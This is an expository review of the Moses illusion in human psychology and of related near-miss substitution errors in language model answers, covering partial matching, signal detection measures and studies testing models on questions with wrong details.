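# Near-miss substitutions in language model answers and the Moses illusion

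## Two kinds of error: overlooking a wrong name and giving one

The Moses illusion, also called a semantic illusion, is a common mistake in which people answer a question as if it were correct, although one term has been replaced by a closely related wrong one and they know the fact that exposes the error. The name comes from the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people reply "two", although in the Bible Noah took the animals. The question rests on a false presupposition, something untrue that the questioner takes for granted. Erickson and Mattson, who first described the effect in 1981, got such replies to about half of their altered questions, as Speckmann and Unkelbach recount in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (2020). The wrong term is called the impostor. Moses is a strong impostor for Noah because the two are close in meaning, whereas Richard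 Nixon would be a weak one that does not fool people.

Language models make an error that looks related. One question in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, asks for the surname of an American guitarist and rock singer, the son of an actor, whose first name is Elvis. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) shows GPT-4 choosing "Presley" from the options. The right answer is Perkins, because the musician Elvis Perkins is a son of the actor Anthony Perkins. Models that write their own answers instead of choosing from a list err in a similar way. In *Popular but Wrong*, a study of confident errors, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) found that the wrong names were often better known than the right ones, or mentioned more often with the subject of the question. A near-miss substitution is a wrong answer like "Presley", which names something of the same kind as the right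 answer and closely associated with it.

The Moses question contains a wrong name that the answerer overlooks, while the Elvis question contains no error and the answerer supplies the wrong name. Most experiments on the Moses illusion measure how often people overlook an error. Participants answer a list of questions, some of them altered, and the experimenter counts how many altered ones get an ordinary answer. Most research on the factual accuracy of models measures how often they produce an error, by giving a model a sound question and comparing its answer with a reference.

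The errors also differ in how easily a reader can detect them from the answer. "Two" is correct about the Ark, so someone who saw only the answer could not tell that there had been an error. A reader can see that "Presley" is wrong by comparing it with the clue about the actor. But like someone hearing the Moses question, the reader has a plausible sentence containing a wrong but related name, and may overlook the error.

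### What the two errors would have to share

Forty years of research on overlooking wrong names could predict what models produce only if the two errors have a common cause. The best candidate is partial match, which means accepting a question because enough of it fits a stored fact, without comparing every term. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, describe memory as a network of connected concepts. A question sends activation along the connections, and the chance of missing a wrong term grows with the number and strength of its links to the stored story. Moses and Noah are both old, bearded men of the Bible with a story about water. Nixon has no obvious link to the Ark, so the mismatch is easier to notice.

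If this is also to explain why people give a wrong name, the links that make a reader overlook "Moses" must also bring the name to mind when someone asks who took the animals. Kamas and colleagues describe an unpublished experiment that provides some direct evidence of this in people. Participants first answered questions like the one about the Ark, and later answered a direct question such as who took the animals. Those who had earlier seen a version with the wrong name gave that name as their own answer 13.8% of the time, compared with 2.7% after the correct version and 3.3% after a version that named nobody. For the questions that fooled people most easily, the rate was 21.5% after the version with the wrong name and about 5% after the other two.

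So people who read a wrong name can later give it as an answer, most often where the illusion is strongest. But this is a carry-over lasting several minutes in people who had just read the wrong name. GPT-4 had not just been given a misleading question about Elvis Perkins that contained "Presley", though the name was among its options. The experiment also doesn't show whether people prone to one error are prone to the other.

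An answerer would also have to judge its own candidates as loosely as it judges other people's questions. The evidence for this is more recent and rather weaker. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch puzzles in which an answer has to fit several clues. Wrong answers from two strong models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, and from the best human solver usually fit one or two clues and failed the rest. Partial match predicts this pattern, but a solver who checked every clue, found nothing that fit them all, and gave its best guess would produce it too.

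A shared name can also lead people to overlook a substitute. Shafto and MacKay (2000), in *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, asked people about the famous line that Louis Armstrong spoke when he first set foot on the moon. People usually took the question as valid, although they knew that Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician who never went there. The case of the two Elvises is similar, except that there the shared name is part of a true question and the model supplies the rest.

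With language models there is another reason to expect a connection, since the same network processes the question and generates the answer. But there is also reason to expect that one error could become less common without the other. To point out that Moses is the wrong name, a model has to contradict the person who asked, and developers can train it to be more or less willing to do that. Making it more willing could prevent many cases of overlooking a wrong name, yet leave the model just as likely to give one itself, as with "Presley".

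### How a model arrives at a name

A language model builds its answer out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text written so far. A program then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer, made of tokens a₁ to aₙ, to a question q is therefore a product:

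P(answer | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Ni and colleagues used the simplest rule for picking each token, which is to take the most probable one. This procedure does not require the model to compare the finished name with each clue in the question. Many newer models write out some reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may well include this comparison, but the model generates it the same way, token by token.

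The probabilities come from training, in which developers run the model over a very large body of text and repeatedly adjust it to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Frequent names and pairings are therefore reinforced often, and English text continues "Elvis" with "Presley" far more often than with "Perkins". For "Perkins" to become the more probable continuation, the words "son of an actor" have to shift the probabilities enough to overcome the usual pairing. That can happen only if the model has learned the connection between Elvis Perkins and his father well enough from the few texts that mention it.

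Frequency could plausibly cause near-miss substitutions in this way, but it is harder to show that it caused any particular error. Ni and colleagues could not see the training data of the models they tested, so they used counts from Wikipedia and its companion database, Wikidata, as stand-ins. They describe their results as correlational.

### Prominence and association

An entity's prominence is how well known it is regardless of the question, which differs from its association, or how strongly it is tied to the other terms of the question. Ni and colleagues measured prominence by the number of Wikipedia pages in different languages linked to an entity, and association by the number of Wikipedia documents that mention both the entity and the subject of the question.

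Another measure of prominence is Wikipedia page views, which *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) puts on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores agreed fairly well with signals of familiarity taken from the models themselves (an average rank correlation of 0.70 over 22 models). In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-V2-Lite picked Marguerite of Valois (1.00) when the right answer was Marie de' Medici (0.356). Both women were married to Henry IV of France, so Marguerite is also closely connected to the right answer, and the example cannot show whether her greater fame caused the error.

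A wrong name can be prominent without being closely associated with the right answer, or the reverse. Michael Curtiz directed *Casablanca*, but a model asked who directed it might answer Alfred Hitchcock or Hal B. Wallis. Hitchcock is much better known than Wallis but had no part in the film. Wallis produced it, but few people outside film history know his name. Ni and colleagues suggest that models err in both ways, sometimes naming a better-known director and sometimes the film's producer.

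Readers of the Ark question notice the error when the wrong name is Nixon, even though he is very famous. People seem to overlook a wrong name only when it is associated with the right one. A model, however, may give a wrong name just because it is famous, if it falls back on famous names when it cannot retrieve the right one. Findings about the Moses illusion might then predict answers like "Wallis" quite well but be no help in predicting answers like "Hitchcock".

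### Ruling out ignorance

Someone who answers "two" because they have never heard of Noah lacks the relevant knowledge, so their error is not an instance of the Moses illusion. The same is true of a model that never learned that Elvis Perkins exists. Researchers identify such cases with a knowledge check, a separate direct question that tests whether the person or model has the fact needed to avoid the error. An error by a person or model that passes the check is a known-but-unused error.

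In people, ignorance accounts for very little of the Moses illusion. Speckmann and Unkelbach asked their participants afterwards, in an open question, which biblical figure took two animals of each kind on the Ark, and did the same for 39 other items. Participants knew the critical term 73.2% of the time. They gave an ordinary answer to 54% of the altered questions over all items, and to 52% once the researchers removed the items each participant did not know.

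Abdallah and colleagues had five openly available models answer a set of difficult questions without options, and the models got 34.9% right. Only then did the models get a choice of answers. Without the first step, a researcher would have mistaken many gaps in knowledge for failures to use it. But the models also sometimes failed to use what they knew. On the questions they had answered correctly, they still chose a wrong option about half the time when every wrong option was better known than the right one.

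The check is strict because it requires people to recall the name, and a person may recognise that Moses is wrong without being able to come up with Noah. Taking the test first can also make people more likely to fail the check. Kamas and colleagues, who also ran their check after the test, noticed this among people who had seen the altered question, and concluded that they had underestimated the illusion by dropping those cases. A researcher testing a model can easily avoid this effect by asking the direct question in a fresh conversation.

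### Sensitivity and criterion

Even with a knowledge check, the number of altered questions that get past someone is a poor measure of how well that person spots them. A person who objects to every question will catch every Moses. Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists first used in studies of perception, separates the ability to tell altered from sound questions (sensitivity) from the readiness to call any question wrong (the criterion). Let H be the share of altered questions that the answerer calls wrong, and F the share of sound questions that the answerer calls wrong. Then:

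d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a share into the point on the standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. The point is measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

Sensitivity, d′, is 0 when the answerer rejects altered and sound questions equally often, and it rises as the gap between the two rates grows. The criterion, c, is positive when the answerer is reluctant to call questions wrong and negative when they are eager to, following the convention in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999). Someone who rejects 90% of altered questions and 90% of sound ones has a d′ of 0 and a c of −1.28, but would score 90% on a test made up entirely of altered questions.

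Kamas and colleagues applied this method to the Moses illusion, and one of their experiments shows why it was needed. They printed the critical word of some questions in capitals (MOSES or NOAH) and told participants that the capitals might help. The shares below are the ones they reported, and d′ and c are calculated from those shares using the formulas.

| Critical word | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
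| Ordinary letters | 0.48 | 0.04 | 1.70 | 0.90 |
| Capitals | 0.62 | 0.09 | 1.65 | 0.52 |

With capitals, people caught 62% of the altered questions instead of 48%, but they also rejected more than twice as many sound ones, so H alone overstates the benefit. Sensitivity hardly changed. Most of the change was in the criterion, meaning that people had become more suspicious. Kamas and colleagues calculated d′ for each person and then averaged, which gives higher values (2.34 without capitals and 2.23 with them) but the same conclusion. A different measure of sensitivity, which does not assume bell curves, did show a small improvement, so the capitals may have helped a little.

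That disagreement comes from the assumptions behind d′. As Stanislaw and Todorov explain, d′ is independent of the criterion only if the evidence for "this question is wrong" follows a bell curve for both altered and sound questions, with the same spread. A simple yes-or-no test cannot confirm this. Another problem is that a good model may never reject a sound question. F is then 0 and z(0) is minus infinity, so the researcher has to adjust the shares slightly or use another measure. A researcher who gives a model only altered questions has no F, and cannot distinguish a model that detects the wrong name from one that rejects every question.

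## The Moses question: what the human experiments found and what they predict

Kamas and colleagues first applied signal detection theory to the Moses illusion in 1996. Earlier experimenters only counted illusions and changed the wording to see what raised or lowered the count. These earlier results show fairly clearly which wrong names people fail to notice, but less clearly why.

### The first experiments

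In the first of their three studies, Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might contain an error and have no answer, then showed them the questions one at a time on a computer. Only four questions were altered. According to Speckmann and Unkelbach, participants answered 52.3% of these as if they were unaltered, although a knowledge check showed that they knew the right terms. With so few altered questions, the average depends heavily on which four the experimenters chose, and many later experiments found rates closer to a third.

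In the second study, participants judged statements true or false, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and the share of errors fell to 26.5%. The wrong name now came first, where readers might pay it more attention. But Erickson and Mattson had also replaced a question with a statement, and that change alone may account for much of the fall. In *Moses and the Ark*, a doctoral thesis on the illusion, Büttner (2002) tested the same facts in both forms and found more errors with questions. The position of the wrong name within a statement seems to matter little. In Dutch experiments by van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans (1997), which Büttner tabulated with other results from two decades of earlier research, participants missed a wrong name close to the right one 25.3% of the time at the start of a statement and 24.2% of the time at the end.

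The third study varied the name. Some people read about Moses on the Ark, others about Adam, Abraham or Nixon. More people missed the error when the name was closer in meaning to the right one, and nobody missed it with unrelated names like Nixon. The exact rates are uncertain. Speckmann and Unkelbach give 52.3% for all the names that did fool people, but this is exactly the same figure as in the first study and looks like a slip. Büttner's table, which is probably more reliable, has 35.8% for the original impostors and 33.2% for others chosen for their closeness in meaning.

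### Where the sentence directs attention

If people miss "Moses" because they are focusing on the number of animals, they should notice it more often when the sentence emphasizes the name. Brédart and Modolo (1988) tested this in French by comparing statements like "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark" with statements that put the two animals in the opening phrase instead. People missed the wrong name 9.2% of the time when it was in the opening phrase and 34.1% of the time when it was not.

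Rearranging a sentence can also make it harder or easier to read, so Brédart and Docquier (1989) kept the grammar the same and underlined and capitalised either the wrong name or another word. The illusion rate was 13.5% when they emphasised the wrong name and 31.7% when they emphasised another word, so the effect of emphasis did not depend on the grammar.

Baker and Wagner (1987) found a smaller effect, in which people were more likely to miss a false detail when it was in the less important part of a sentence. One of their sentences described bloodletting with rats instead of leeches. In short written passages, people caught 80% of such errors in a main clause and 69% in a subordinate one. When two clauses of equal rank were joined by "and", they caught 78% or 79%, whichever clause held the error.

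### Closeness in meaning

The best-supported finding is that more people miss a wrong name when it is closely related to the right one. Van Oostendorp and de Mul (1990), working in Dutch, found that people made errors on 29% of statements with a closely related name and 16% with a less related one. People who spotted the wrong name took longer when it was closely related, while those who missed it took about as long in either case. According to Büttner, van Oostendorp and de Mul took this to mean that readers check how well the ideas in a sentence fit together as they read, and stop checking once the fit is good enough.

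Van Oostendorp and Kok (1990) went a step further and created the connection themselves. Before the test, their participants memorised pairs, each made up of a concept from one of the sentences and the wrong name that would later appear with it. It was as if someone had drilled them to respond "Moses" to "ark". Büttner gives these error rates:

| Wrong name | Pair not learned | Pair learned |
|---|---|---|
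| Less related | 17% | 32% |
| Closely related | 30% | 44% |

Learning the pair raised errors by about 15 percentage points whether or not the names were close in meaning. A less related name that people had just learned in such a pair was as deceptive as a closely related name that they had not. This suggests that meeting two terms together is enough to make a wrong name acceptable, even if it has little in common with the right one. The finding is important for a comparison with language models because they learn from text in which some names occur together very often.

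Hannon and Daneman (2001) compared strong and weak impostors in English. People answered correctly 53% to 56% of the time with strong impostors and 64% to 68% of the time with weak ones, so they still got about a third of the questions with weak impostors wrong. Researchers have since used these questions to test language models.

The most recent experiments confirm that people miss an impostor more often when it is more similar to the correct term. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, gave 200 people trivia questions with either strong impostors, such as Moses, or weak ones, such as Goliath. A separate group rated how similar each altered question was to the original on a scale from 0 to 100, averaging 38.7 for the strong impostors and 23.2 for the weak ones. With unlimited time, participants correctly rejected 30.1% of the questions with strong impostors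 and 47.2% of those with weak ones. When they had five seconds and also had to remember a pattern of crosses, they rejected 13.5% and 28.9%. Participants who saw weak impostors did no better or worse on questions without impostors than those who saw strong ones, so it is unlikely that they had simply become more suspicious.

### Names that sound alike

A similar sound alone has rather little effect. When Erickson and Mattson used substitutes that only sounded like the right term, the average error rate was 13.5%, almost all of it from one question. According to Büttner's table, the rates for the four questions were 0%, 0%, 1% and 53%.

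Shafto and MacKay, who asked about Louis Armstrong on the moon, argued that shared sound can produce an illusion by itself. One of their examples is a question about the American war that came before the 1868 impeachment trial of Andrew Johnson, a former vice president. Samuel Johnson, the English dictionary-maker, shares only a surname with him. Theodore Roosevelt is close in meaning, since he too was a vice president who took over after an assassination. Lyndon Johnson is close in both sound and meaning, and impostors of this kind fooled people most often. In one experiment, participants detected 91% of unrelated names, 70% of names close in meaning and 51% of names close in both ways. In *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, they also report that people had not simply misheard the names. But they did not check whether participants knew the relevant facts, so some of these errors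 may have come from ignorance.

Büttner doubts that sound is the cause. Both Armstrongs were famous Americans, and "Armstrong" alone fits the first moon landing. On this view, people recognize the shared surname as part of what they know about the event, so they miss the wrong first name.

### How well the rest of the question fits

A wrong word may also escape notice because everything around it is right. The clearest evidence comes from a question that requires no special knowledge. Barton and Sanford (1993) asked people, "When an airplane crashes, where should the survivors be buried?" Survivors are alive, so nobody should bury them. In Büttner's summary, 26% to 46% of people noticed this, depending on the wording. When the accident was a bicycle crash, 73% to 93% did. People associate plane crashes with both survivors and burials, but they don't usually associate bicycle crashes with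 either.

Barton and Sanford also added a short introduction to the question. Detection was 76% when the added information was irrelevant to the burial and 49% when it was relevant, so only relevant detail made the problem harder to notice.

The evidence is weaker for wrong names. Hannon and Daneman varied how strongly the rest of the question pointed to the stored fact, and a stronger context lowered correct responses by only three or four points. Reder and Kusbit (1991) varied the number of terms connected with the answer. People correctly rejected 61.7% of altered questions with fewer such terms and 42.1% with more. But the illusion rate, which Büttner could give for only some of the participants, was 33% in both cases. The longer questions apparently made people fail in other ways, such as saying they did not know. The figures in Büttner's table therefore don't clearly support Speckmann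 and Unkelbach's claim, citing this line of work, that more matching terms strengthen the illusion.

### Four explanations

Reder and Kusbit ran their experiments mainly to find out where in the process people go wrong. They considered four possibilities: people notice the error but politely ignore it, they never take in the wrong word, they retrieve too little from memory, or they retrieve enough but compare it too loosely with the question.

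They used two tasks to separate these. In the literal task, participants had to answer unaltered questions and say "can't say" to altered ones. In the gist task, they had to overlook any error and answer the question the questioner evidently meant, so "two" was the right response to the Moses question.

Two findings count against the idea that people notice Moses and answer "two" out of politeness. First, participants were faster and more accurate in the gist task than in the literal task, with 76% correct compared with 57% in one experiment. If they had noticed Moses and were only being polite, the literal task should be at least as easy, because they would already have done the work it requires. Second, Kamas and colleagues add that people also make the mistake when they only have to judge a statement true or false, which gives them little reason to be polite.

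Speckmann and Unkelbach thought cooperation could still be part of the cause, although nobody consciously decides to ignore the error. The gist task might be easier just because it matches the relaxed way people normally read, and people may read that way because they expect others to ask sensible questions. However, the illusion persisted when the two researchers offered "can't say" as a possible answer to every question.

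The second possibility is that people's eyes or ears skip the wrong word. Erickson and Mattson had participants read the questions aloud, and they still missed the error. Reder and Kusbit showed questions one word at a time, at a pace participants controlled. Someone who skips "Moses" should spend less time on it, but people who missed the error spent, if anything, slightly longer on the wrong word than people who caught it. This is evidence against skipping only if time spent on a word reflects how thoroughly a person takes it in.

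To test whether memory was at fault, Reder and Kusbit had participants study the facts beforehand. For example, a participant might read that Clark Kent changes into Superman in a phone booth, and later get a question about him changing in a toll booth. Studying made the facts more available, raising correct answers in the gist task from 74.7% to 96.2% in one experiment. But the rate of illusions in the literal task fell only from 35% to 31% across two experiments combined, and from 29% to 24% in another. Incomplete memory may therefore contribute a little, but people still missed errors about facts they had read minutes earlier.

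The remaining explanation was partial match. In the version that Kamas and colleagues describe, a person sets a level of overlap that is good enough for the situation and accepts each term that reaches it. They also assume that a question has a fixed amount of activation to divide among its words. If Nixon replaces Noah, his name receives a share but passes none to the story of the Ark, so the story becomes less active and the question feels wrong.

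The argument works by ruling out alternatives, so it depends on the list of alternatives being complete. No one independently measured how much overlap is enough, which makes it easy to explain a result afterwards by saying that the required overlap must have been low. Still, the account explains why the closeness of the substitute matters and why studying the facts hardly helps. Van Oostendorp and de Mul suggest that readers check whether a sentence is coherent. Their account differs in detail, but it also holds that people stop before they have compared everything.

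Partial matching is also useful because people rarely meet a fact in exactly the form in which they stored it. If memory required exact matches, people would reject many good questions. Kamas and colleagues cite the Russian psychologist Alexander Luria's patient S., who remembered almost everything exactly as he had experienced it. S. had trouble recognising faces because they kept changing with mood and circumstances.

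Reder and Cleeremans (1990) proposed that a small artificial neural network could work in this way. As Büttner describes it, the network passes a pattern of activation from input units through a hidden layer to output units, and learns by back-propagation, which adjusts the connections to reduce the error in the output. Reder and Cleeremans chose this design because such networks can cope with incomplete or slightly distorted input. Developers also train language models with back-propagation, on a much larger scale. This similarity makes partial match a reasonable guess about language models, but it isn't evidence that they use it.

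### Better detection or more suspicion

Kamas and colleagues accepted that partial matching causes the illusion, but doubted that anyone had shown how to reduce it. Brédart and Modolo did not test correct versions of their key statements, such as "It was Noah who took two animals", so people may just have become more suspicious of any name that the sentence emphasized.

Their own first experiment shows the problem. Participants studied the relevant facts with either the critical term (NOAH) or the answer (TWO) in capitals. They later missed the error in 24% of the altered questions if they had seen NOAH capitalized, compared with 33% if they had seen TWO. But capitalizing the critical term also lowered correct answers to unaltered questions from 94% to 90%, and sensitivity, the ability to tell altered questions from unaltered ones, did not differ reliably between the two conditions.

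The table below shows three further experiments and includes only questions whose facts the participants turned out to know. As before, d′ and c are calculated from H, the share of altered questions that people called wrong, and F, the share of sound questions that they called wrong.

| What Kamas and colleagues changed | Condition | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer and look for errors | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.39 | 0.95 |
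| Task | Only look for errors | 0.62 | 0.11 | 1.53 | 0.46 |
| Letters | Ordinary | 0.53 | 0.04 | 1.83 | 0.84 |
| Letters | Critical word in capitals | 0.66 | 0.06 | 1.97 | 0.57 |
| Question just before | Unrelated | 0.47 | 0.04 | 1.68 | 0.91 |
| Question just before | About shared features | 0.48 | 0.04 | 1.70 | 0.90 |
| Question just before | About distinguishing features | 0.59 | 0.03 | 2.11 | 0.83 |

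The change of task tested whether people answer "two" because they find the answer before they finish checking the question. If they do, they should become much better at spotting errors once they no longer have to answer. They caught 62% of the altered questions instead of 40%, but they also rejected twice as many sound ones. Kamas and colleagues found a clear change in the criterion (how readily people called a question wrong) and no reliable change in sensitivity (how well they told altered questions from sound ones).

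Using capitals had the same effect as in the earlier experiment with MOSES and NOAH, and this time the experiment also checked whether participants knew the relevant facts. Sensitivity, the ability to tell distorted questions from normal ones, rose a little. The criterion, the threshold for calling a question distorted, shifted more.

Only the last experiment raised sensitivity without reliably shifting the criterion. Just before the Ark question, some participants answered "What sea did Moses part?", a question about something that distinguishes Moses from Noah. Others answered a question about which religions study the story of Moses, which would have the same answer for Noah. The sea question reduced illusions to 30%, compared with 41% after the religion question and 42% after an unrelated one.

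Kamas and colleagues conclude that people compare features of a word, such as "biblical" or "parted the sea", rather than the whole word. Writing Moses in capitals draws attention to the name, but it strengthens both the features he shares with Noah and those he doesn't, so the balance between them stays the same. Thinking about the Red Sea strengthens only the features that distinguish him from Noah. This explanation fits the results well, but it rests on one successful experiment with 43 students.

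Their claim that people can hardly get better at detection is stronger than the evidence for it. Capitals raised sensitivity in two of their experiments, and the comparison of tasks involved only 52 people, too few to rule out a modest improvement.

Later experiments support their warning about suspicion. Van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans told some participants to care only about accuracy and others to balance accuracy with speed. The error rate was 18.3% in the first group and 32.9% in the second, but the first group also objected to sound questions more often. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, hard-to-read print also helped people catch altered questions but made them answer fewer sound ones correctly.

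Extra time does help people detect errors, at least compared with answering in five seconds while remembering a pattern. Beucler and colleagues had people answer under those conditions and then reconsider the same question without a deadline. In their first experiment, correct responses to altered questions rose from 20.4% to 35.9%, so people still missed most of the errors. Correct answers to sound questions also rose, from 89.1% to 92%. They would have fallen if people had only become more suspicious.

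### Four predictions for language models

If language models handle questions by partial match, or by anything that has the same effects, the human results lead to four predictions.

1. Errors rise with the closeness of the substitute. When researchers put several wrong names into the same question, a model should accept the close ones most often. In people, closer impostors produced about twice as many errors in two of the Dutch experiments, though the gap was smaller in English. A model that accepted Nixon as readily as Moses would have a different problem, such as a habit of answering whatever anyone asks.

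2. Many errors are known-but-unused. A model that replies "two" to the Moses question should often reply "Noah" when someone asks directly who took the animals. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found the same in people, who overlooked many errors and later showed that they knew the facts. People may even half-notice the error. Beucler and colleagues found that quick wrong responses to altered questions came with an average confidence of 72%, compared with 90% for correct answers to sound questions.

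3. Errors rise as more of the remaining question fits the stored fact. Here the researcher keeps the wrong name and adds true details about the Ark. Partial match predicts more errors, because the details increase the overall fit. A model that compared the name with every detail would have more chances to notice the conflict, and should make fewer. The burial question supports this prediction in people, but the results for wrong names are mixed, so a failure here would count less against the comparison than a failure of the first prediction.

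4. Warnings help, partly by making the model readier to call any question wrong. The human evidence for this is indirect. Most of the experiments warned everybody, so they show that people make errors despite a warning and do not measure how many more they would make without one. The closest comparison is the instruction to care only about accuracy, which reduced illusions and increased false objections.

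These predictions concern behaviour, so a model could meet them without anything like human memory. It may have learned that "two" is the most probable continuation of almost any question about animals and the Ark. A related name such as Moses would barely change that probability, while more details about the flood would raise it. The first and third predictions would then hold even if the model never compared the question with a stored fact.

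These predictions are also about overlooking a wrong name. Applied to producing one, the first would mean that wrong answers tend to be closely related to the right one, and the second that a model often gives the right answer when the question is worded differently. Both extensions are plausible, but the human experiments did not test what people write when nobody has supplied the wrong name, apart from the carry-over effect that Kamas and colleagues observed.

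### Related names and famous names

None of these experiments varied how well known the impostor was while keeping its closeness the same. Büttner's table of experiments from 1981 to 2001 lists what each experimenter changed, including focus, closeness, sound, position, instructions and prior study, but not fame. Beucler and colleagues had people rate how similar their altered questions were to the originals, but not how well known the impostors were.

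Some of the effect that researchers attribute to closeness could come from fame. In the questions that Beucler and colleagues used, Lincoln is a strong impostor for Washington and Nixon a weak one, and McDonald's is a strong impostor for Burger King and Taco Bell a weak one. In both pairs, the closer name is probably also the better known.

Van Oostendorp and Kok's experiment with memorised pairs comes closest to separating fame from closeness, because it changed what people had recently learned about a name without changing the name's meaning. But memorising the pairs strengthened the name's association with one particular sentence and did not make the name more prominent in general.

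The human experiments therefore predict that models will accept related substitutes, but not that they will favour famous ones. To find out whether fame matters for people, an experimenter could ask about the cherry tree that Washington supposedly chopped down, replacing him with Lincoln in one version and James Monroe in another. Both were American presidents, but Monroe is much less famous. If raters judged the two equally close to Washington and people still failed to notice the swap more often with Lincoln, fame would have an effect of its own.

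## Language models given questions with a wrong detail

Researchers began giving language models questions like the one about Moses in 2022 and 2023. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) write in *Deflating Deflationism* that early or smaller models often answered "two" to the Moses question. But that question was already a poor test, because psychologists had been writing about it since 1981. A newer model that replies "it was Noah" may only be repeating text about the illusion from its training data, so a fair test needs questions that are not in that data.

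### Fifty new questions

For *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) hired freelancers to write 50 new illusions without telling them the hypothesis. One asks which famous artist designed la Sagrada Familia, a church "located in Madrid". The church is in Barcelona, but it is tempting to answer "Antoni Gaudí" without correcting the error. Another asks where on their bodies whales have their gills. The researchers gave the questions to OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4 and to 455 people, who each saw one illusion.

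They sorted the replies by hand. A reply counted as correct if it identified the question as invalid, and as intuitive if it gave the tempting answer. Everything else, from nonsense to the name of the wrong artist, went into a group they called atypical. Whenever a model gave the tempting answer, they reset it and asked for the relevant fact directly, for example where the Sagrada Familia is. If the model got that wrong, they moved its original reply to the atypical group. The remaining intuitive replies were therefore known-but-unused errors, made by models that gave the relevant fact correctly when asked directly.

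Most replies from the smallest models were atypical, because these models could not follow the question or lacked the facts. Larger models had enough knowledge to give the tempting answer. GPT-3-davinci-003, a late version of GPT-3, gave it for 72% of the questions and objected to 18%. These responses cover 90% of the questions, so the model nearly always had the necessary fact but usually failed to use it. This is good evidence for one of the four predictions from the human experiments, that many errors come from failing to use a fact the model has.

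People gave the tempting answer 64% of the time and objected 26% of the time. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that davinci-003 was more prone to the illusion than people. But with 50 questions and one reply to each, the model's true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%, which includes the human rate. They also describe the knowledge check only for models, so some of the people may not have known where the church is.

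The pattern changed abruptly with the ChatGPT models. Without writing out any reasoning first, ChatGPT-3.5 objected to 74% of the questions and ChatGPT-4 to 88%. Greater knowledge can hardly explain this, since davinci-003 already had most of the facts. Greater size probably can't either, since Hagendorff and colleagues think ChatGPT-3.5 is about as large as davinci-003. OpenAI made ChatGPT-3.5 by training davinci-003 further for conversation. The researchers suspect that this training made the difference, but OpenAI published too little about it for them to check.

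They also tried two ways of helping davinci-003. When they added the sentence "Think carefully and check the question for invalid assumptions", correct replies rose from 18% to 54%, and tempting answers fell from 72% to 28%. When they instead put ten or more other illusions with their correct solutions before the question, the model objected to over 64% of the questions.

Both results fit the prediction that warnings help. But all 50 questions and all the examples were altered, so the results don't show whether the warning would also make davinci-003 object to an ordinary question, such as where the Eiffel Tower is. The model did have to recognise an actual problem with the question, so objecting indiscriminately would not always have earned a point. Still, atypical replies rose from 10% to 18% after the warning, and some of these may have been objections to details that were correct.

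### A much lower score for ChatGPT

Another test from the same period had very different results. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) ran twelve classic experiments from the psychology of language on ChatGPT, using the January 2023 version for this test, and Vicuna, an open chat model with 13 billion parameters. For the Moses illusion, they used Hannon and Daneman's questions, which comprise 54 sentences in three conditions. For example, the correct version of one question is about which comic strip Snoopy, a black and white dog, belongs to. In the strong impostor version he is a cat, and in the weak impostor version he is a mouse.

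The researchers told the models to answer each question, or to say "wrong" if they found an error in it, and gave an example of such an error. They presented every sentence 1,000 times. ChatGPT reported an error in 13% of cases with a strong impostor and 17% with a weak one. Hannon and Daneman's human participants responded correctly more than half the time even with strong impostors.

The gap between 13% and 17% is in the direction that partial match predicts, since ChatGPT missed the closer impostor more often. The gap was statistically significant at first (p = 0.036), but not after Cai and colleagues left out sentences that earlier papers had used as examples, some of which might have been in ChatGPT's training data. Repeating each sentence 1,000 times measures ChatGPT's response to that sentence very precisely, but the sample is still only 54 sentences.

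Vicuna reported errors in only 2.2% of questions with strong impostors, 1.7% of those with weak impostors and 0.2% of those with no wrong detail. These rates are so low that they provide almost no evidence about whether an impostor's closeness to the correct detail affects detection.

Unlike Hagendorff and colleagues, Cai and colleagues included sound questions, so their figures allow a rough estimate of sensitivity and criterion. ChatGPT's rate of false objections rounds to 0.00, so it was below 0.5%. That puts d′ above 1.45 and c above 1.85 for strong impostors. When Kamas and colleagues had people answer questions and look for errors at the same time, d′ was 1.39 and c was 0.95. On these numbers, ChatGPT could tell altered questions from sound ones about as well as those people could, and it missed so many because its threshold for saying "wrong" was extremely high. The estimate is crude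 because ChatGPT and the people answered different questions, and because the 13% average could come from a few sentences that ChatGPT nearly always rejected and many that it never did.

### Why the two studies disagree

ChatGPT caught 74% of the errors in one study but only 13% to 17% in another from about the same time. The studies differ in at least four ways.

The most likely reason is that the studies gave different instructions. Hagendorff and colleagues let the model reply freely, so it could correct the question and answer it in the same reply. ChatGPT-4 did this with the Sagrada Familia, placing the church in Barcelona and then naming Gaudí. Cai and colleagues made their models choose between an answer and the word "wrong". A model trained to be helpful may well choose the answer when it can easily identify the comic strip the user means. This would also explain why the model almost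 never replied "wrong" to a question that had no error.

The two groups also scored replies differently, but the knowledge check does not explain the gap, because it only moved replies from "intuitive" to "atypical" and left the share of correct ones unchanged. The check matters more for interpreting the errors. Cai and colleagues report no such check, so ChatGPT may have missed some of the wrong details in their study because it did not know the facts, though it presumably knew the one about Snoopy.

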